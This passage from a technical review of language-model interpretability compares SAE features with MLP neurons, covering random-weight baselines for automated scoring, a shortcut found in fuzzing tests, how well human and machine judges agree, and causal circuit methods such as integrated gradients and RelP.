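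### Random networks of other sizes

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* extends this control to the deeper Pythia models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers trained SAEs on each model's residual stream and on several random versions of it. In one version, they replaced every weight with random noise of the same average and spread. In another, they kept the trained embeddings, which turn tokens into vectors, and randomised everything else. As a control, they gave the trained model fresh noise in place of each token's vector, so the same token got a different vector each time it appeared.

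In the largest model, fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. In the smallest models, the trained version had a larger lead. The paper describes Bricken and colleagues' scores as effectively separating trained from random one-layer models. This is true of their output-token test, but the random model scored higher on simulation.

The random models' features again tended to fire on one or a few tokens. In the trained models, but not the random ones, features responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect if they represented more abstract concepts. A researcher who looked only at the average score would miss this difference, so the paper recommends also reporting a random baseline and some measure of how abstract the features are.

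*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests the SAE instead of the network. It finds that SAEs with random feature directions score close to fully trained ones. This is a greater problem for the idea that SAEs discover a network's own concepts, because the network here is trained and only the feature directions are random. However, these directions are still part of an SAE that fires sparsely, so they differ from the random directions that scored badly in AlexNet.

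Scores that use no language model can fail in the same way. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) tested measures of monosemanticity on features from CLIP. One measure gave trained SAEs nearly the same scores as untrained ones and random activations on both image collections tested, and another failed on one of the collections. However, scores based on matching features to concepts labelled by people fell sharply for the untrained and random versions.

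At least one automated score avoids this weakness. Paulo and colleagues also strengthened features while a model was writing, then measured whether the resulting text made their description of each feature's effect more likely. This test scored features from a trained SAE differently from those of a random one. It also gave good scores to many features that people would have dismissed on the basis of fuzzing. One of these makes the model write words related to reputation, although the text that activates it has no simple description.

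### High scores without reading the description

A judge can also score well because of how the test items are made. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 1,001 fuzzing runs for 500 features of GPT-2 Small, stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for features and their descriptions. In passages that activate the feature, the fuzzing software marks only the stronger activations, an average of 1.9 tokens. In passages that don't, it marks an average of 3.6 random tokens, because it includes weak activations in the count that sets how many to mark.

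A rule given the number of tokens the software marks in the inactive passages can therefore identify those passages by counting. Without using the description or the words, it is right 96.9% of the time, compared with 83.8% for the language models, when active and inactive passages are given equal weight. A version that has to infer this number from the marks reached 90.2% on another 500 features.

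Chen found no sign that the language models were using this shortcut. When he removed it and retested one model, its score stayed about the same. So the finding does not show that published rankings are wrong, but a score of 84% is not, on its own, evidence of a good description. A fairer baseline is the judge's score when it is given a description of a different feature. In a simulation test on natural text, one judge's predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the real activations when it had the right description and 0.01 when it had the wrong one.

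OpenAI's original scores for neurons look weak by this standard. For 400 neurons in GPT-2 XL, GPT-4's predictions had an average correlation of 0.16 with the real activations. The files list each neuron's five most activating passages first, and a rule that used only this order reached a correlation of 0.23. The descriptions may contain some information about where in a passage a neuron fires, but they evidently explain very little of what these neurons do.

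### How well machine and human judges agree

Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate how well descriptions of 81 features fitted 700 passages, on a scale from 1 (unrelated) to 4 (describes the activations). They compared each feature's average rating with its automated scores. The rank correlation was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. With 81 features, those differences are too small to show which of the three agrees best with people. Two other automated scores, which don't ask a model for a direct judgement, reached only 0.34 and 0.32.

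A correlation of 0.69 is high enough to compare the averages of two large groups of units, provided the judge errs in the same way for both, but too low to decide whether a particular feature is clear. The scores are also for descriptions of features, so a clear feature with a bad description would get a low score from both people and language models.

Paulo and Belrose avoided that problem by giving both people and language models the test described earlier, in which the judge sees no description and has to find the one passage of five that does not activate the feature. In the later version of their study, which covers 105 features, people were right 64% of the time. The rank correlation between their accuracy and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was 0.83. The true agreement may be higher, because people saw only 10 to 20 items for most features, which leaves an error of about 12 points in each human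 score.

People generally did better than Claude. This is reassuring because it suggests that Claude was not succeeding by using patterns too obscure for people to see. However, the people were the researchers themselves, who may be better at the task than most.

In one variation of the test, Llama 3.1 70B had to pick the odd one out of five passages that all activated the feature, one at a different strength from the other four. When four were strong and one was very weak, it picked correctly 51% of the time. When four were weak and one was strong, it did so only about 13% of the time, below the 20% expected from guessing. Perhaps it picked the passage that fitted the concept least, and a passage with a strong activation usually fits best. People did not take this version of the test, so we don't know whether they would make the same mistake.

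Language models also disagree with one another about borderline cases. Puri and colleagues compared GPT-4o mini, the judge they used for *FADE*, with the larger GPT-4o on about 288,000 ratings of whether a concept was present. The two models agreed on 89%, but GPT-4o rated the concept as absent in 85% of cases, so a judge that always answered "absent" would have agreed with it nearly as often. Where GPT-4o rated a concept as partly present, the smaller model agreed only 45% of the time. *FADE* discards these partial ratings, which removes many of the disagreements but also the cases where a unit's meaning is least clear.

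Neither of the studies that compared language models with people included neurons. The studies show that models can rank features in roughly the same order as people, but not whether models judge neurons as fairly as features. A model that writes one short phrase for each unit could miss second and third meanings of a neuron that a patient person would list. The best evidence against a large bias is that Bricken and colleagues' human rater and Claude both rated features much higher than neurons.

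### When a feature stays silent on matching text

Most of these tests start from text on which the unit fires and check whether the description fits, which measures specificity. Sensitivity is how often the unit fires on text that matches the description. A description can score high on specificity and low on sensitivity. For example, every passage that activates the feature for "under someone's belt" contains the word "belt", so the description "belt" looks perfectly specific. But if someone wrote ten sentences about belts and only one used the idiom, the feature would fire on one of the ten.

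*Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that sensitivity was harder to measure than specificity, because producing text about a concept without biasing the sample is difficult. In one basic check, the researchers gave the model the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages. A feature for the bridge had the highest average activation of any feature in every language. The result is impressive, but it covers only one feature, which they chose because its meaning was easy to state.

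The examples used to write a description affect its sensitivity. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions based on only the strongest examples were short and specific but missed many of the weaker activations. Descriptions based on the whole activation range covered more of them but were sometimes too broad to be useful. Researchers who use top examples both to write descriptions and to test them will not notice either problem.

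Of the tests above, clarity in *FADE* comes closest to measuring sensitivity, because it starts from the description and produces new text. Clarity is also the only one of *FADE*'s four measures on which neurons score higher than features. Part of the reason may be that a narrow feature needs an exact description. Improving the prompt by giving the describing model 20 worked examples instead of none raised the features' clarity from 0.53 to 0.61.

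Better descriptions can't solve the whole problem, because some features themselves have gaps, such as the feature for words starting with L that fails to fire on "lion". A person or a language model could look at a hundred passages that activate it, see an L-word in every one, and write a description that fits them all. They would find the gap only by testing the feature on L-words chosen without looking at its activations.

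## Causal tests: circuits built from features and circuits built from neurons

Researchers test which units matter for a behaviour by changing the units' activations and recording how the output changes. Ratings and descriptions cannot show this. Researchers can then count how many features, or how many neurons, it takes to reproduce the behaviour. In 2024 they needed far fewer features than neurons, but later work found that much of the difference came from which neurons they had counted and how they had ranked them.

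### How researchers find a circuit

Marks and colleagues start with pairs of inputs that differ in one respect, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". They measure the model's behaviour by m, the log-probability of "are" minus the log-probability of "is". They then want to know how m would change if the model read "The teacher" but one unit had the activation it has on "The teachers". If a is the unit's activation on the singular and a′ its activation on the plural, then:

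effect of the unit = m("The teacher", with a replaced by a′) − m("The teacher")

A unit with a large effect helps the model choose between "is" and "are".

Measuring this directly takes a separate run of the model for every unit, so researchers usually estimate it. The simplest estimate uses the gradient, which is the rate at which m changes with the unit's activation:

effect of the unit ≈ (a′ − a) × ∂m/∂a

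This estimate can be wrong when m doesn't change linearly with a unit's activation. Suppose m rises one for one with the activation until the activation reaches 2, and then stays flat. If the activation is 3 on "The teacher" and 1 on "The teachers", replacing the first value with the second lowers m by 1. But the gradient at 3 is zero, so the estimate is zero. Integrated gradients, a more accurate method, averages the gradient over several points between the two activations. Half of these points are below 2, where the gradient is 1, so the average is 0.5 and the estimate is 0.5 × (1 − 3) = −1, which is correct.

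Marks and colleagues used ten such points. They averaged each unit's estimated effect over many pairs of inputs, kept the units whose effect exceeded a threshold, and selected the connections between them with a similar calculation.

### How they test it

The selected units are only a candidate circuit, because the estimates can be wrong and units can interact. Researchers test it by ablation, which here means replacing a unit's activation with its average over the dataset, so that the unit carries no information about the particular input.

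Let m(M) be the average of m for the intact model, m(∅) its average when every unit is ablated, and m(C) its average when only the units in circuit C are left alone. The faithfulness of the circuit is the share of the behaviour that it reproduces by itself:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Completeness uses the same formula but ablates the circuit and keeps everything else. Writing m(not C) for that average:

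completeness = (m(not C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0, because nothing outside it can produce the behaviour.

The phrase "The athlete that the managers like" should continue with "does", not "do". Arora and colleagues define m as the difference between the logits of the two verbs. Suppose "does" leads by 4 in the intact model and by 0 when every unit is ablated. If it leads by 3.4 with only the circuit working, the faithfulness is 0.85. If it leads by 0.6 with only the circuit ablated, the completeness is 0.15.

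A circuit can score well on faithfulness and badly on completeness. If a model has two separate mechanisms that each produce the right verb, a circuit containing just one of them will have a faithfulness near 1. But the model will still produce the right verb without that circuit, so the circuit's completeness will also be near 1, which is a poor score on that measure.

Neither measure involves people. A circuit of 5,000 unintelligible units could get perfect scores on both.

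### Features against "neurons" in Pythia-70M

Marks and colleagues applied this method to four kinds of sentence in which a verb has to agree with its subject. Fewer than 100 features and other nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 "neurons" to account for half. Ablating a few nodes from the feature circuits eliminated the model's performance, whereas hundreds of "neurons" had to be ablated for the same effect.

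Counting nodes favors the feature circuits. The SAEs' reconstruction errors made up 1–15% of the variance in the activations, and Marks and colleagues added these errors to the circuit as an extra kind of node. An error node is a vector of 512 numbers, but it counts as one node, the same as a "neuron" that outputs one number. They acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair, so they also tested circuits without error nodes. Removing the MLP and attention error nodes did limited damage, but removing the residual stream error nodes severely disrupted the model.

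They also examined and explained one feature circuit. For sentences like the one about the athlete, some features detect whether the main subject is singular or plural, others detect the start of the clause that interrupts the sentence, and others promote the matching form of the verb. The explanation is easy to follow, but the circuit has 86 nodes and a faithfulness of only 0.21. Marks and colleagues set a high threshold to keep the number of nodes manageable, so most of the behaviour depends on nodes they left out.

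### Counting the hidden neurons

The "neurons" in these circuits were of the same kind that the ARENA members rated, and they included the outputs of MLP blocks. Arora and colleagues repeated the agreement test on a much larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, and compared the MLP outputs with the hidden MLP neurons. They used 300 pairs of inputs to find each circuit and 40 others to test it. Circuits of hidden neurons were about a hundredth the size of circuits of MLP outputs, which lack a privileged basis.

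Circuits still needed somewhat more hidden neurons than SAE features. Arora and colleagues closed this gap by replacing integrated gradients with RelP, which handles nonlinear functions differently. Llama's MLPs use SiLU, which multiplies its input x by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on x. Near x = −1.28, SiLU's output is −0.28 but its gradient is zero because the curve is at its lowest point, so an ordinary gradient would give no credit to the units that produced this input. RelP gives them some credit because it treats the multiplier as a constant, about 0.22 here. It treats attention weights and normalisation similarly. Arora and colleagues used these simplifications only to rank the neurons, and tested the resulting circuits on the original model.

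With RelP, about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons (less than 0.05%) were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, comparable to SAE features. This count excludes the attention layers, so the circuit doesn't show how information about the subject reaches the verb. Arora and colleagues also studied questions where the model must work out which state a city is in before naming the state's capital. They found small sets of neurons for the intermediate step and could change the answer by altering them.

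Subject-verb agreement may be a favourable test for neurons. In the toy models described earlier, the most important concepts tended to get their own neurons, and predicting English text constantly requires tracking whether a subject is singular. A test based on rare facts might give a different result.

### What the error terms cost

A circuit of neurons needs no error nodes. In a circuit of features, keeping the error nodes leaves part of the circuit without an interpretation, and removing them means that the circuit describes a less capable model.

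Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs then available into a model's residual stream usually made its predictions about as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. A feature circuit that spans several layers needs several SAEs, which could make the predictions even worse. The estimate applies to the SAEs of 2024 and depends on extrapolated curves relating computing power to performance. Neel Nanda replied that finding the right curve is difficult.

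One argument for features is that a circuit of 200 neurons is only useful to a person who can interpret the neurons. *Do we need sparsity afterall?* (2026) points out that *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* explains its circuits through a few highly interpretable neurons that the researchers picked by hand. This doesn't affect the causal results, but it leaves open whether a person could make sense of the other neurons. *Do we need sparsity afterall?* reports encouraging but tentative results from Gemma-2-2B. The neurons with the most influence on the output had sharper peaks of activation than the average neuron, and a few were interpretable once the researcher compared similar prompts. But this was a 20-hour exploratory project with a handful of prompts.

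Features may also represent concepts that no single neuron does. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) studies transcoders, which learn features that predict an MLP block's output from its input. Many of these features are copies of single neurons. The others represent many additional interpretable concepts, which supports using learned features, but they vary between training runs and do not match how the MLP's output responds to small changes in its input. A person may therefore understand these features without learning how the block works.

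### Groups of neurons found without choosing a task

Most studies of circuits begin with a task that a person has chosen. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, instead searched Llama 3.1 8B for groups of neurons that tend to matter on the same prompts:

1. For each of ten million prompts, they estimated how much every neuron influenced the prediction of the next token, and kept the top five in each layer.
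2. They linked pairs of neurons that appeared together much more often than their separate frequencies would predict.
3. They used an algorithm to split the resulting network of links into groups of up to 128 neurons.
4. They tested the groups on another ten million prompts.

The tests use KL divergence to measure how far an intervention moves the model's probabilities for the next token. If the model was certain of a token, a divergence of 0.2 means that the token's probability fell to 82%, and a divergence of 0.7 means that it fell to 50%. A group passes on a prompt if it meets three conditions. Removing the group must cause a divergence of at least 0.7. Keeping the group while removing the other MLP neurons in the same layers must cause a divergence of at most 0.2. Removing both must cause a divergence of at least 0.7, since otherwise a group could meet the second condition only because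 its layers hardly mattered. A few neurons that are influential on a large share of prompts always stay in place.

One group of six neurons in six layers makes the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. On prompts ending in "an", removing the six caused a median divergence of 4.99. Keeping only those six and four of the permanently active neurons, out of 86,016 neurons in those layers, caused a median divergence of 0.053. The group is also specific to this job, since 99.7% of the 20,339 prompts on which the full group passed the tests ended in "an".

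The neurons in this group can largely replace each other. Shilov and colleagues removed every combination of the six on 100 prompts, with the other MLP neurons in those layers switched off. The strongest neuron alone produced most of the group's effect, but removing any one of the six made almost no difference. A researcher who tested neurons one at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered. Other groups lack this redundancy. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the average divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

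How much of the model's behaviour these groups explain depends on what counts as an explanation:

| Requirement | Share of new prompts |
|---|---|
| A group explains at least 1 layer | 10.3% |
| A group explains at least 4 layers | 8.7% |
| A group explains at least 12 layers | 3.3% |
| A group of at most 16 neurons explains at least 1 layer | 6.7% |

Randomly shuffled groups reached 3% on the first requirement, so chance could account for a substantial part of the 10.3%. "Explains" means only that the group accounts for what the MLP neurons in those layers contribute to the prediction while the rest of the model keeps working.

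Most of the groups do simple things. When a language model sorted a large sample of them, 42% completed common phrases such as "each other", and another 20% made particular words less likely. Fewer than 4% looked up information or calculated something. Shilov and colleagues may have missed more complex mechanisms because they examined only the last token of each prompt. In "2+5=", for example, the neurons that respond to the 2 and the 5 do so at earlier tokens. Small groups of neurons may therefore explain more than the 10.3% found with this method.

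### Whether a neuron's meanings are really unrelated

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that when a neuron seems to have several meanings, the researcher has usually missed what they have in common. Cammarata works at the AI company Goodfire and co-wrote *Zoom In*, which presented the car detector in Inception v1 as evidence that networks spread concepts across unrelated neurons. He now thinks that he and Olah misread this evidence, because no later part of the network uses the combination of dog neurons that was supposed to store "car".

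Cammarata's alternative explanation is that neurons acquire related meanings as they develop. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step makes sense, but a person who sees only the finished neuron's examples could find them puzzling, and a rater looking for one specific meaning would probably give the neuron a low score. If he is right, such neurons are easier to explain than superposition would suggest, though the explanation may not be obvious at first.

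He estimates from preliminary audits of the model Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main function and about 7% have two related ones. (A neuron has two poles because its output can be positive or negative.) He does not yet understand another 2–4%. These figures are not comparable with the median score of 0 in Bricken and colleagues' rating study. His essay is an informal working hypothesis, and he says that the share depends on how many weak activations are included and what counts as a single thing. A blinded rater and a fixed rubric are supposed to prevent the researcher from making those judgements.

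*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion study also from Goodfire, provides more systematic evidence. The researchers studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token to a few of its many MLP blocks, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in these experts to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

Tigges and colleagues then sorted each neuron's strong activations by which other parts of the model caused them and which parts used them. Most neurons had either a single role in this sense or one that mattered far more than the rest. The researchers also had AI agents write a description of each neuron. A language model that read the description could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron. Its token-by-token predictions of strong activations were also good enough to undo 73% of the damage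 from removing the neuron, where 100% is the most that such predictions could undo.

The 95% is less impressive than it looks because the passages that did not activate the neuron were random text, which is often easy to reject with even a rough description. The 73% is harder to achieve, but it covers only strong activations, so it can miss a neuron's other meanings. Tigges and colleagues reply that weak activations matter much less to the model, and their removal experiment supports this. They accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

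inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested whether the removal result holds more widely. Across 23 models, the share of neurons needed to stay within the same 2.9% increase in loss generally fell as models got larger, but the number needed per token rose. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. A person could not follow 286,000 neurons even if each one had a single clear meaning. The study also found that the model Tigges and colleagues used keeps about 18% of its active neurons under their rule, not 7.8%, if one includes an expert that processes every token and that they had left untouched.

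Looking at what a neuron does to the output can also reveal what seemingly unrelated inputs have in common. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron that fires for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John". Raters who saw only the text that activates this neuron would probably have called it polysemantic. In about 1% or fewer of the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

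These findings do not rule out superposition elsewhere in the model. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects it in the residual stream, because compression is needed much more there, but not in the MLP neurons, because interference would create too much noise. If that is right, researchers may need learned features to study the residual stream even if neurons are adequate for the MLPs.

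### Training a model to have clear neurons

Researchers can also train the model differently to avoid having to choose between neurons that are hard to interpret and imperfect features. *Sparse Transformer* describes a five-layer language model in which only the eight most active of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer can fire on any token. The other neurons' activations are exactly zero, whereas SoLU only weakened them.

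These neurons scored 0.866 in the detection test reported earlier, against 0.565 for those of the smallest ordinary model, but two larger ordinary models are fairer comparisons. One that predicts text equally well scored 0.605, and one with the same number of neurons scored 0.667. Most of the improvement therefore comes from limiting how many neurons can fire, not from having more neurons. However, the model with this limit needs eight times as many neurons as the ordinary model that predicts text equally well.

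The circuits are also small. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons preserve 95% of the probability that the model gives to "eat". Some respond to words in the prompt, some respond to hunger, and some promote verbs. When the researchers set a hunger neuron to a strongly negative value, "eat" became much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" became more likely. Of the 15 other prompts they tried, 14 needed no more than 50 neurons to preserve 95% of the probability, with a median of 12.

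The researchers then trained an ordinary, denser MLP to imitate the sparse one. Each neuron in the copy mixed about 150 of the original neurons. This shows that compression can produce mixed neurons in a model trained on real text, which is evidence against treating all polysemanticity as apparent. But the text consisted of short stories for children, and the experiment does not show how large the drawbacks of such a design would be in a large general-purpose model.

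### From a circuit to an explanation

A person may learn little about how a model performs a task even from a small circuit with a large causal effect. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found circuits for individual examples of six tasks and checked whether the same neurons kept appearing. When each circuit contained the top 10% of neurons, only about 4% of the neurons in a typical example's circuit also appeared in at least half of the other examples' circuits. Circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP blocks were much more consistent, at 78–89%. But removing one of these circuits often harmed other tasks about as much as its own, whereas removing a neuron circuit mainly harmed its own task.

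So neurons may be too small a unit to give one explanation for a whole task. But these circuits contain at least 22,000 neurons, and the few hundred most important ones might recur more often. The neurons in a circuit also depend on the method used to find it. Of all the neurons that RelP or a version of integrated gradients selected, only 16% were in both methods' circuits. Li and Subramani report preliminary evidence that circuits of features are no more consistent or specific than circuits of neurons.

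Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They take the title from a brain-scanning study in which researchers using standard statistics found signs of social emotions in a dead fish. They recommend testing an explanation against specific alternatives, as the shuffled-weight experiments did for features.

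Units that are easy to describe are not always the best for controlling a model. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three language models. They used language models to score how interpretable each SAE's features were and how well the features worked for steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the model's activations while it generates text. SAEs with higher interpretability scores tended to be better for steering, but the association was weak. In about 65% of pairs of SAEs, the more interpretable one was also better for steering, compared with the 50% expected if the scores were unrelated.

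The association disappeared when Wang and colleagues selected the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next token. The analysis compared averages for whole SAEs, not individual features, so it does not show that obscure features steer better. The interpretability scores also have the weaknesses of other scores from language models. Still, the missing association is a reason not to choose an SAE for steering by its interpretability alone.

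Neurons can also be useful for steering models. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected neurons by what makes them fire and what they add to the output. These neurons steered models about as well as methods that need training, but they usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers did.

None of these studies reports a blinded test of whether people can understand a whole circuit. The closest is an experiment by Marks and colleagues that measured how a person's judgements affected a classifier. They trained the classifier to distinguish professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses, so it could succeed by detecting gender. A person then inspected the features in its circuit and removed those that seemed irrelevant to profession. On balanced data, the classifier's accuracy at identifying profession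 rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and its accuracy on the group it classified worst, such as female professors, rose from 24.4% to 76.0%.

The person evidently understood the features well enough to predict what removing them would do. But the experiment was not blinded, and the researchers gave up on doing the same with neurons. A direct comparison could show participants either a circuit of features or a circuit of hidden MLP neurons for the same behaviour, and ask them to predict how removing one part would change the model's answer.
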